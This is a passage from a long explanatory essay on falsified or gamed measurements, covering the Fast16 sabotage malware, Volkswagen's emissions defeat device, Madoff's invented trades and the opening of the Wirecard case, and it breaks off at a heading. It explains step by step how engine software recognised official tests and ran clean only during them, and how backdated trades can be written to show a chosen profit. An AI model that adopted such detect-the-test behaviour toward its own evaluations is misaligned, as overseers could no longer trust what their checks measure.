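The name Fast16 became public before the code did, in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. One file listed the names of drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could recognise other countries' software and avoid interfering with friendly operations. The entry for "fast16" read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

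In October 2017 somebody uploaded a copy of the software to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs. Zero Day suggests the uploader may have been one of the Shadow Brokers. Guerrero-Saade found the file in 2019 but could not work out what it was for. Even in 2026 only one of the site's antivirus programs classed it as malicious, with limited confidence.

The file looked like an ordinary Windows service of its time. It contained a reference to a driver called fast16, which linked the file to the leaked list. Most analysts who examined the driver took it for a rootkit, a tool that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. This was a reasonable mistake, since rootkits also intercept files as they are read from the disk. The rules contained the sabotage, but analysts could make little sense of them without knowing which program they would change. Guerrero-Saade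 told Fountain that he could not simply buy the decades-old physics software he needed for comparison.

AI models made the same mistake at first. According to Red Sky Alliance's repost, SentinelLABS had five models examine the software on their own, and the best answer was that it was a rootkit. Two of them were far more useful as assistants. With their help, a less experienced analyst could do in eight to ten hours what had taken Vitaly Kamluk, Guerrero-Saade's collaborator, three weeks. By July a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed the whole investigation in stages under human supervision. In one run it found that some rules also matched PKPM and MOHID, and proposed that Fast16 might be a harmless compatibility component. It withdrew the idea after checking whether the matches formed a working set of changes.

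### Author, target and effect

Researchers can test what the code does by running it or tracing its instructions. SentinelLABS and Symantec both did so, and both identified LS-DYNA as a target. Researchers can only infer who wrote Fast16, whom it was for and what it achieved.

The leaked list is the main evidence about who wrote Fast16. A note telling NSA operators to carry on suggests that the software belonged to the agency or an ally, but does not show which. SentinelLABS also found version markings of a kind that programmers used on older Unix systems, often in government or military work, but it names no author. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not reply.

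The evidence that Fast16 targeted a nuclear weapons programme is strong, because the conditions it checked for fit a nuclear implosion and hardly anything in commercial engineering. The evidence that the programme was Iran's is weaker. Albright told Zero Day that the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all pointed to Iran, but he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Zero Day nevertheless describes nuclear experts as certain. Albright's institute is more cautious and calls Iran "a credible target" in its own analysis, the opening of which appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. The institute, Symantec and Zetter worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

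Intelligence agencies have also disagreed about whether Iran had a weapons programme to sabotage in 2005. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its programme in 2003. Israeli and German agencies agreed about the halt but said that work resumed in 2005. Published research does show that people in Iran used both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN in those years.

The effect is the least certain of the three. The entry in the NSA's list suggests that somebody used Fast16, and the support for many versions suggests an operation that lasted for years. But nobody has established when the attackers released it, whether the victims ever found it, or whether it delayed a weapon. No published account includes a falsified result from a real project or the recollections of an engineer who saw one. Fast16 got past nearly all the antivirus programs that scanned it, but it is still unknown whether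 it also deceived the engineers.

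## Volkswagen and the cars that ran clean during emissions tests

Volkswagen sold several million diesel cars with software that kept the exhaust clean during official emissions tests. On the road, the software let the engine emit far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), polluting gases that contribute to lung disease. The company admitted this to American regulators in September 2015. Stuxnet and Fast16 falsified numbers, but the laboratory instruments that tested Volkswagens measured the exhaust correctly. Regulators wrongly concluded from these accurate readings that the cars also ran clean on the road.

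Under American regulations, a *defeat device* is any device or program that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use. The regulations make exceptions for starting the engine, emergency vehicles, preventing damage or accidents, and conditions that the official test already largely covers.

### A public test and an expensive problem

To compare models fairly, regulators give every car the same test. The car stands on rollers so its wheels turn while it stays in place, and a driver follows a published graph of speed against time while instruments measure the exhaust. The American city cycle, FTP-75, imitates an urban trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The rules also fix conditions such as the laboratory's temperature. Because all this is public, an independent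 laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer also knows exactly what the car's sensors will register during it.

Manufacturers had a reason to use that knowledge, as Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, explain. A diesel engine injects fuel into hot compressed air, where the two mix unevenly and produce soot as well as NOx. The usual ways of reducing NOx each have a cost:

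- *Exhaust recirculation* feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers NOx but produces more soot.
- A *storage catalyst*, also called a lean NOx trap, holds NOx for between 30 and 300 seconds. The engine then has to run on a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear it, which uses more fuel and makes more soot.
- *Urea injection* treats the exhaust with a fluid sold as AdBlue. It works better than a storage catalyst, but the car has to carry the fluid and somebody has to refill the tank.

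A filter catches the soot. It obstructs the exhaust as it fills, so roughly every 500 kilometres the engine has to spend 10 to 15 minutes burning it clean. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000. A car that kept its NOx low all the time would therefore have used more fuel and worn out its filter early. Keeping NOx low only during a half-hour laboratory test avoided almost all of the extra fuel use and wear.

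At Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, the problem was the size of the AdBlue tank. A Munich court found that engineers had miscalculated and that the company wanted to avoid fitting larger tanks afterwards. dpa-AFX's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig* reports that a department head asked his staff for "intelligent solutions".

### How the software ruled out a test

A small computer, the engine control unit, reads the car's sensors and decides how much fuel to inject and how much exhaust to recirculate. Bosch built the unit in these cars and wrote its code, which the carmakers adjusted by setting constants. Contag and colleagues studied the code together with Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They could not be completely certain that the documents were genuine, but they checked important parts against the code, and those parts matched.

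The documents call the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. In 2005 it affected little besides fuel injection and contained no description of any test. By 2009 it also influenced exhaust recirculation, the soot filter and several other systems. It worked in these steps:

1. *Check the conditions at the start.* Coolant, fuel and oil each had to be between −50 and 140 °C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is normal at about 2,000 metres above sea level. If so, the engine began in its clean setting. Nearly every journey met these conditions, as did every test.
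2. *Compare distance with time.* The software stored pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and the longest distance that a car on a certain test could have covered after a given number of seconds.
3. *Rule out tests one by one.* When the car's distance fell outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that pair for the rest of the journey.
4. *Change the setting.* Once it had ruled out every pair, the software switched the engine to its road setting.

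A timer that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough, or a count of engine revolutions, could also end the clean setting. The distance curves first appear in software from May 2007, with five pairs at first, then seven, and later ten.

A simplified example, with invented figures, uses two pairs of curves, one for a city test and one for a motorway test. A driver sets off with the engine in its clean setting. After two minutes in side streets, she has covered 0.9 kilometres. That is within the city range of 0.5 to 1.5 kilometres for that time but below the motorway minimum of 1.8, so the software rules out the motorway test. At six minutes she has covered 3.2 kilometres and is still within the city range. She then joins a ring road, and at ten minutes she has covered 9 kilometres, which is above the city maximum of 7. The software has now ruled out both tests, so it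 switches to the road setting and the engine emits more NOx.

She then gets stuck in a traffic jam. Twenty minutes into the drive she has covered 11 kilometres, about as far as a car on the city test would have gone, but the software keeps the road setting because it has already ruled that test out. If a laboratory had run the same car through the city test, the car would have stayed between the curves to the end, and the instruments would have measured emissions only in the clean setting.

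Contag and colleagues also found a steering condition in software for the Volkswagen Passat dated December 2014. A car on rollers goes straight ahead, while most ordinary journeys include a bend. If the steering wheel was more than 20 degrees from its central position for about a second, the software ruled out three of the ten pairs of curves. Those three were looser than the others, and one of them fitted ten different official tests. Without the steering condition, such loose curves would have kept the car in the clean setting on many ordinary journeys.

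Californian regulators were already investigating Volkswagen when this version appeared, and they had begun to try unfamiliar tests. A detector that matched more kinds of test would have helped Volkswagen deceive them, although the code contains no explanation for the change.

### Why the mistakes were harmless to the cheat

The detector could mistake an ordinary journey for a test, in which case the car ran cleanly for longer than necessary, using a little more fuel and leaving some soot in the filter. Volkswagen could tolerate this happening often, but the detector could hardly ever be allowed to mistake a test for an ordinary journey, because the regulator would then measure the high emissions.

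The engine therefore started in its clean setting and left it only when something had ruled out a test. Contag and colleagues point out that a detector like this can be crude as long as it doesn't mistake a test for normal driving. The tests are defined so precisely that one fast stretch of road can be enough to rule them out. Because the beginning of a normal drive could also be clean, somebody who took portable instruments on a very short trip might have found nothing unusual.

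The laboratory's reading was accurate, just as a dipstick's is when a contractor fills the tank on the morning of the inspection. Better instruments or another laboratory running the same public cycle would have confirmed it. Only driving the car in a way that matched none of the stored curves would have given a different result. Before the scandal, a European Commission working group on the gap between tests and real driving favoured road tests and laboratory cycles generated at random by a computer. A random cycle would probably have fallen outside the tighter curves, but it might still have fitted the loose ones with the steering condition.

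### A survey of engine software

To find out how widespread the detector was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for it. The program looked for code that used the elapsed time to look up values on two curves and then checked whether the distance travelled lay between them. It then compared those curves with the published test cycles. This was possible because the engineers had stored each test as a list of numbers, and nobody writes such a list for an AI model that has learned to recognise tests.

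The study's introduction reports that 406 of 926 software images (versions of the software as installed in a control unit) contained a potential defeat device. The results section gives slightly different totals, with 963 images submitted and 924 successfully analysed. Of the 406 images, 333 had at least one active pair of curves. The rest had only curves that no journey could satisfy, so their detector could never match a test. The researchers also confirmed that the detector changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images.

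These figures do not give the proportion of cars with a defeat device, because the researchers took whatever images they could get from tuning enthusiasts and from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, and one image might run in a few cars or in many thousands. Some of the 406 images date from after the scandal broke, the latest from October 2016. Matching curves in those later images show that the code still compared journeys with tests, but they do not show that the engine still polluted more as a result.

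### General Motors and Fiat

Carmakers had earlier used much simpler conditions to switch engine settings. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This kept the cars from stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests were then run with the air conditioning off, so they never showed the problem. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

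Contag and colleagues also examined the Fiat 500X and found a device that depended mainly on a clock. The car cleaned its storage catalyst on one schedule for the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, or until the engine had used 1.3 litres of fuel. It then cleaned the catalyst less often, and so emitted more NOx. The documents label the two schedules "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The researchers note that 1,600 seconds is about as long as a standard test.

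In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler announced that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run their emission controls only during one. Both statements could be literally true of a car that uses a timer, because a timer does not detect the test and also gives ordinary drivers 26 minutes of cleaner running. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their study. They found strong evidence that Bosch had created both the Fiat and Volkswagen devices, and that the carmakers had then switched them on.

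### The West Virginia road tests

A small university project exposed Volkswagen. European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times as much NOx as the limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars performed under the stricter American limits. The first contact was in November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000.

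*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars from the 2012 and 2013 model years. The team checked the cars for fault codes and found none. It then measured their exhaust with portable on-board instruments while driving them on five Californian routes, which included a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official city cycle at the laboratory of the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The report called the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

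| Car | NOx control | City cycle in the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Storage catalyst | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | No test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

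The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. The emission controls could therefore work on the road.

The study had already addressed several innocent explanations. Faulty emission controls would have shown up in the laboratory, where cars A and B passed easily. The team had checked its portable instruments against the laboratory's. A cold engine usually emits more NOx, but only the official cycle included a cold start, so the road results should have been lower, if anything. Thompson and colleagues did find that car A emitted 19 to 90 percent more NOx while its soot filter was burning clean, but that is far too little to explain emissions of 15 times the limit.

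Even so, the road tests showed only a gap between laboratory and road emissions. The third car also far exceeded the limit on the mountain road, where an engine works harder than on the city cycle, so such a gap should be interpreted with caution. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. A larger study by the ICCT (2014) covered 15 diesel cars and 97 journeys, but it took its American data from the West Virginia tests and so did not provide a second measurement of the two Volkswagens.

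Portable instruments were not new. American rules already required road measurements for heavy vehicles, but nobody had to make them for cars.

### The admission in 2015

After the West Virginia study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and CARB demanded that Volkswagen explain its cars' emissions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015. Volkswagen told the agencies that three generations of its cars had a second engine setting intended to run only during certification tests.

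On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering 2.0-litre diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the standards allowed, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, estimated that nearly half a million of them were in the United States. A week after the notice, the agency said it would start screening cars for defeat devices. In November it issued a notice about certain 3.0-litre cars, and EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015) soon reported that the problem affected all of Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels.

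The September notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position among the things the software sensed. Contag and colleagues later found a steering check in only four of the firmware images they studied, all from December 2014. Most of the images were for European tests, which may explain the difference.

### Estimates of the harm to health

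NOx harms people directly and also helps form ozone and fine particles in the air. Researchers cannot trace a death to a particular car, so they calculate deaths in stages. They estimate how much extra NOx the cars emitted, model how it spread and reacted in the air, work out how many people breathed the resulting pollution, and apply the increase in death rates that earlier studies found among people exposed to dirtier air.

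The calculation begins with the extra NOx the cars emitted. Suppose that half a million cars each emitted 20 times the American limit and drove 15,000 kilometres a year. Each would have exceeded the limit by about 12 kilograms of NOx a year, or about 6,000 tonnes for all of them. Even this estimate is rough, because Car B's emissions ranged from below the limit to 20 times above it, depending on the road. The later stages are even more uncertain, and the number of deaths depends heavily on whether the cars drove through crowded cities or open country.

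A British estimate attributes about 16,000 premature deaths and 96 billion pounds in costs between 2009 and 2024 to prohibited defeat devices. Solicitors Journal's *Campaign groups join Dieselgate legal fight* cites the totals from a report commissioned by ClientEarth, an environmental group, but does not give the method. ClientEarth was campaigning for the release of documents in a court case about the same emissions, so other researchers would need to check the figures before anyone relied on them. The estimate covers defeat devices generally, so it does not show how many deaths Volkswagen's cars caused.

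### The German criminal cases

The only final convictions in Germany concern Audi's larger engines. In June 2023 a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, of 17,177 counts of fraud. It also convicted Wolfgang Hatz, a former head of engine development, and an engineer. All three had confessed. According to dpa-AFX, the court found that Hatz and the engineer had arranged for the defeat devices from 2008, and that Stadler had stopped sales far too late, though he had not ordered the devices. All three received suspended sentences. Stadler's was one year and nine months, and he had to pay 1.1 million euros. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the judgment in December 2025, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Rupert Stadler* (2025) reported.

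The trials of Volkswagen's own staff, in Braunschweig, are going much more slowly. In May 2025, after nearly four years, the court there convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced two to prison and gave the others suspended sentences. All four have appealed, and AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that they regard themselves as scapegoats. Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive when the scandal broke, denies any criminal responsibility. The court has suspended his case because he is too ill to stand trial.

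The fifth and last of the Braunschweig trials opened more than eleven years after the cheating was exposed, with six defendants. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. At the opening, lawyers for two of them rejected the charges and criticised the long delay after the 2021 indictment. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that the court has planned more than 150 days of hearings, up to December 2028, and that four of the trials are now running at once. More than 30 people also face proceedings over allegedly false testimony.

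Volkswagen puts the cost of the scandal at about 33 billion euros so far, according to dpa-AFX's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*. The company had agreed to settle its claims against former Audi chief Stadler for 4.1 million euros, but a court in Celle has ruled the shareholders' approval of that deal invalid. Volkswagen disagrees with the ruling, which is not yet final.

### The English cases and the meaning of "defeat device"

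In England, Volkswagen denied that its software was legally a defeat device, although it had admitted to installing the software in the United States. The High Court ruled against it in 2020. Auto Express' *VW emissions scandal* quotes the judge as calling the software "a fundamental subversion of the test". The Court of Appeal refused to let Volkswagen challenge the ruling. The Car Expert's *High Court rejects Volkswagen appeal over emissions scandal* reports that the company still maintained it owed customers nothing because they had suffered no loss, a question the ruling had left for a later trial.

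In a much larger case that followed, about 1.6 million claimants are suing many manufacturers. The main trial examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. One Essex Court, a set of barristers' chambers, counts around 40 types of alleged defeat device. The manufacturers deny liability and argue that their emission controls complied with the rules.

The judgment of July 2026 was mostly in their favour. According to the High Court's summary in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the official test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test than on the road. It is not enough that the controls work less well on the road. Both sides had agreed that these cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test, so high emissions on the road did not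 by themselves break the law.

By this definition, the court found defeat devices in only three of the 20 vehicles. One was a Mercedes whose device controlled the target temperature of the engine coolant. The company removed that device in an update by December 2015. The other two were Peugeot-Citroën cars that divided their fuel injections in a particular way.

The High Court said that it would have found more defeat devices under a broader definition, including some in the cars of every main defendant, although most of the allegations would still have failed. The American definition depends on what a device does to the emission controls in normal driving, and the old Cadillacs' richer mixture clearly raised emissions. But under the English definition, General Motors could have argued that it had only wanted to stop the engine from stalling.

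Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers consider the judge's definition too narrow and in conflict with decisions of the European Union's highest court. Leigh Day, one of their law firms, argues that England could become the only significant place in Europe where carmakers may freely sell cars with such devices. The judge has since refused permission to appeal, but the claimants can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal britannique refuse d'autoriser l'appel*.

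## Madoff and the invented trades shown to investors and examiners

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, told clients that he was buying and selling shares for them, but the trades on their statements never took place. When clients wanted their money back, he paid them with other clients' money. This is called a *Ponzi scheme*, and it lasts only as long as new money covers the withdrawals. Madoff's clients had only his own paperwork to check, unlike the laboratories that tested Volkswagens, which had real exhaust to measure.

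The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received its first complaint about Madoff in 1992. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he counted six substantive complaints, three examinations and two investigations. No one at the SEC had ever verified Madoff's trading with an independent third party.

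### What the clients saw

Madoff's firm had a large, genuine business as a *market maker*, trading shares with other brokers. It also managed investors' money, much of it from *feeder funds*, which collected money from many people and passed it on to him. Normally a separate *custodian*, which holds securities for their owners, sends clients statements that they can compare with the manager's. Madoff's firm acted as custodian for its own clients, so they had no second set of statements.

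Kotz's office hired consultants to repeat parts of the SEC's examinations. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports their findings and describes papers that examiners had collected in 2005. Monthly statements for two Kingate funds listed purchases and sales with only settlement dates and each share's average price for the day. They left out trade dates, times and individual prices, as well as the funds' holdings and cash. On 10 March 2005, Madoff's firm supposedly traded the shares of 44 large companies for each fund and closed every position by the end of the day.

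Another feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, received trade confirmations that also listed its month-end holdings. On some days, its whole portfolio was supposedly in Treasury bills, which are short-term American government debt. Many institutions in America and abroad can hold these bills, so an examiner would have found them harder to trace than shares.

### How to write a profitable trade afterwards

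Anyone with a list of past prices can invent trades that produce a chosen profit. Suppose that a client has 100,000 dollars and the manager wants to report a gain of 1 percent, or 1,000 dollars, for March. At the end of the month he looks for a share that has risen, and finds one that cost 40 dollars on 8 March and 42 dollars on 29 March. Each share would have made 2 dollars, so he needs 500 of them. He writes a purchase of 500 shares, dated 8 March, and a sale dated 29 March. He reports the other 80,000 dollars as Treasury bills. Ignoring fees and interest, the calculation is:

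number of shares = (chosen return × client's balance) / (later price − earlier price)

For a gain of half a percent, he would write 250 shares instead. If he wanted a small loss to make the record look natural, he could pick a stock that had fallen.

A client who looked up the two prices in an old newspaper would find them correct. Backdated trades, like the recorded pressures in Stuxnet, contain real past values. But the manager cannot change how many shares people traded on 8 March, or how many a custodian held for his firm that night.

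Trades invented with hindsight can also have suspiciously good prices. In 2004, SEC staff found emails from employees of another firm, which had invested with Madoff. The employees had discussed the prices at which he claimed to have traded and concluded that his trades were very unlikely to be legitimate.

### Records for auditors and examiners

Five of Madoff's former employees stood trial in New York from October 2013 to March 2014. They were two programmers, two women who managed client accounts and the firm's director of operations. The main witness was Frank DiPascali, who had run the fraudulent business day to day and had already pleaded guilty. The evidence showed that staff chose trades using past prices and entered them into a computer, which printed the statements and confirmations.

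When auditors and examiners wanted more than statements, programs generated order records from the invented trades and filled in details such as execution times with random values. Staff also produced imitation reports from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central custodian where American brokers keep their shares. They could also stage trading on a screen to convince visitors it was real, with one employee appearing to deal with a European bank while a colleague at another computer played the bank. DiPascali recalled that staff once cooled a newly printed ledger in a refrigerator and threw it around the office so that an auditor would not notice it was new.

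DiPascali hoped his testimony would earn him a shorter sentence, and the defendants claimed that he and Madoff had deceived them too, but the jury convicted all five. The evidence is hard to reconcile with what Madoff told Kotz in prison. In that interview, quoted in Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot*, he said that client statements were the only false documents he had given the SEC's examiners.

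An imitation Depository Trust Company (DTC) report would agree with the client statements because Madoff's office had made both, so it added no evidence that the trades were real. An examiner could check the trades independently only by asking DTC itself.

### Markopolos's argument

Harry Markopolos, a derivatives expert in Boston, worked out from outside the firm that the returns were probably false. He sent the SEC three versions of his analysis. Kotz dates them to 2000, 2001 and 2005, although Markopolos wrote that he first went to the SEC's Boston office in May 1999. The last version had 19 pages and gave 29 reasons for doubt, according to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*. Two of his arguments concerned *split-strike conversion*, the strategy Madoff claimed to follow.

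In this strategy, a manager buys a selection of shares from an index such as the S&P 100, which tracks large American companies. He also buys *put options*, which pay him if the index falls below a set level. He helps pay for them by selling *call options*, which oblige him to pay the buyer if the index rises above a higher level. The puts limit his losses and the calls limit his gains.

Between those two levels, the portfolio still rises and falls with the market. Suppose the puts start to pay 3 percent below the current index and the calls 3 percent above it. If the market drops 10 percent, the manager loses about 3 percent, and if it drops 2 percent, he loses about 2 percent. The strategy should therefore produce many small losses, but Madoff reported steady gains. A hedge fund manager who complained to the SEC in 2003 pointed out that Madoff's returns had been uncorrelated with the stock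 market for more than ten years.

Madoff would have had to predict the market with extraordinary accuracy to avoid losses by selling his shares just before each fall. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that SEC staff accepted his explanation that he had a "gut feel" for the markets.

The other argument concerned the number of options. One S&P 100 contract covers 100 dollars' worth of shares for each point of the index, or 60,000 dollars when the index is at 600. The subject line of Markopolos's email to the SEC, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (Markopolos, 2009), gave the size of the fund. Protecting 30 billion dollars of shares at that index level would take 500,000 put contracts, and the strategy also requires calls. Markopolos considered the volume unrealistic. Anyone could compare Madoff's claims with the trading that the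 Chicago options exchange reported, and the hedge fund manager had been unable to make them match.

According to the emails from 2004, it was also inconceivable that Madoff could have found enough parties to take the other side of the options if he had arranged them privately with banks, outside any exchange. Other private firms looked into Madoff and found no sign that anyone was trading options with him. Although they had no power to demand his records, many concluded from this kind of evidence that investing with him would be unwise.

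These arguments did not establish what Madoff was doing, but Markopolos offered two explanations. One was *front-running*, in which a broker uses his knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. Markopolos thought this unlikely and called the other explanation, a Ponzi scheme, "highly likely".

### Why the SEC discounted him

Markopolos's analysis impressed the SEC's Boston office, but Madoff was in New York, so Boston referred the case there. New York had turned down the 2001 version one day after receiving it, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme* (2009). In 2005 the head of the Boston office wrote to his counterpart in New York, and Boston later checked that someone had taken the case. In the Senate Banking Committee's 2010 record of a hearing on the SEC's failure, Kotz says Boston would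 probably have uncovered the fraud if it had kept the case.

The New York investigators discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and because they suspected he wanted a reward. Kotz found the suspicion unreasonable. The SEC could have paid Markopolos a reward for exposing front-running but not for exposing a Ponzi scheme, and he had argued that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Markopolos had pointed this out in his submission, in a passage that Skinner (2008) quotes. The investigators also turned down his offers of further evidence.

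Madoff's reputation also helped him. He had served on SEC advisory committees, and he told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to become the agency's next chairman. Many staff did not believe that someone with his reputation could be running a Ponzi scheme. Kotz looked for corruption and found no evidence that a financial or personal connection with Madoff had influenced the agency's work.

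### What the SEC examined

The SEC's inquiries mostly concerned other possible offences.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | What staff concentrated on | Evidence from outside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme | The associate | DTC records, which staff obtained from Madoff |
| Washington examination, 2004 | The hedge fund manager's complaint | Front-running | A request for trading data, which staff drafted but never sent |
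| New York examination, 2005 | The other firm's emails | Front-running | A reply from Barclays reporting no recent transactions in Madoff's account |
| New York investigation, from 2006 | Markopolos's 2005 submission | Whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and what his investors had been told | A report that he held no options on a certain date |

In 1992 the SEC made sure that the associate's customers got their money back. Staff apparently did not consider that Madoff might be repaying them with other clients' money. The repayment showed only that he had enough cash for those customers.

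The two later examinations ran at the same time, and neither team knew of the other until Madoff told one of them. Washington's unsent letter was addressed to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then supervised American securities firms. Staff said they didn't send it because the data would have taken too long to review.

In New York, Madoff first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in the strategy after January 2004. That contradicted what outsiders knew of the strategy, and some Fairfield confirmations for 2005 listed options trades. Barclays mentioned in its reply that a British affiliate also dealt with a Madoff company, but nobody at the SEC contacted the affiliate. The official who received the reply did not think it needed following up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it.

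The examiners noticed inconsistencies, but they generally asked Madoff to explain them and accepted his answers. Their supervisors gave them little support, and one told them to move on when the allotted time ran out. One team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the feeder funds.

The SEC's inquiries reassured investors who had doubts about Madoff. When a potential client hesitated, he would mention that the SEC had already examined his firm. It had, but its examiners had not established whether the shares existed.

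### The call to the custodian

In May 2006 Madoff testified to the SEC's investigators without a lawyer, to give the impression that he had nothing to hide. He told them that his trades went through DTC and gave them his account number. ABA Journal quotes his later recollection of what he expected: "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over." Nobody called DTC, and Kotz described the failure to check the trading with any independent third party as perhaps the most egregious in the investigation.

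The consultants obtained the missing records in 2009. They compared the shares that Fairfield supposedly owned on 26 January 2005 with what DTC had recorded for Madoff's firm that day. For 14 large companies, the confirmations implied a holding of 35,682,300 shares, but DTC had recorded 90,200. Most of those 90,200 shares probably belonged to the market-making business.

They also compared Kingate's supposed trades with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to the NASD for the same 14 companies over four days in March 2005. For every company on every day, Kingate's figure was 2 to 12 times the total for the whole firm. On 14 March, for example, the two Kingate funds had supposedly traded 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle, while the firm had reported about 136,850. The true gap was larger, because Madoff had other feeder funds and the firm's total included its genuine market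 making.

At the Senate hearing, Kotz agreed that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. The consultants were more cautious. Madoff had told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and American trading data would not have covered those trades. The consultants pointed out that few people traded American shares in Europe at those hours, so he could hardly have bought and sold several hundred thousand shares of each company there every day. He might also have claimed that a foreign custodian held the shares. The consultants thought the DTC records would have prompted further questions, and that the answers would probably have revealed the scheme. Even if one call had led to several others, it would have disproved what Madoff had said under questioning.

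The SEC had access to the data, but Madoff's clients and their auditors did not unless the law specifically gave it to them, so they could not have made the same comparison of trades.

### The withdrawals of 2008

Clients could test Madoff by asking to withdraw money, and for years he paid them. But during the 2008 financial crisis, clients asked to withdraw about 7 billion dollars, far more than he had left. In December he told his sons that the investment business was a fraud, and they informed the authorities. He was arrested on 11 December, pleaded guilty the following March and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

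Reports of the fraud's size vary because they measure different things. ABA Journal calls it a $65 billion scheme, roughly the total balance on clients' last statements. Most of that money had never existed. Estimates of the cash that clients paid in and did not get back usually range from $17 billion to $20 billion, before later recoveries.

For example, suppose a client paid in $1 million, withdrew $400,000 over the years, and had a final statement showing $3 million. She believed she had lost $3 million, and may have planned her retirement around that balance, but she had lost $600,000 in cash. Another client with the same final balance might have paid in $1 million and withdrawn $1.5 million. He had lost no cash, and the extra $500,000 had come from other clients. The trustee who wound up the firm calculated claims from payments in and out, and sued to recover money from many of those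 who had withdrawn more than they put in.

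## Wirecard and the confirmed bank balances that could not be found

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, reported that trustees in Asia were holding about 1.9 billion euros for it, but nobody has ever found the money. Wirecard's outside auditor, EY, was responsible for checking whether the cash existed, whereas Madoff's clients had no right to question his custodian. EY approved the accounts for years before it refused to sign those for 2019.

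In 2018 Wirecard replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. In June 2020 it became the first DAX company to collapse. About 50,000 shareholders lost 24 billion euros, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

### How an auditor verifies cash

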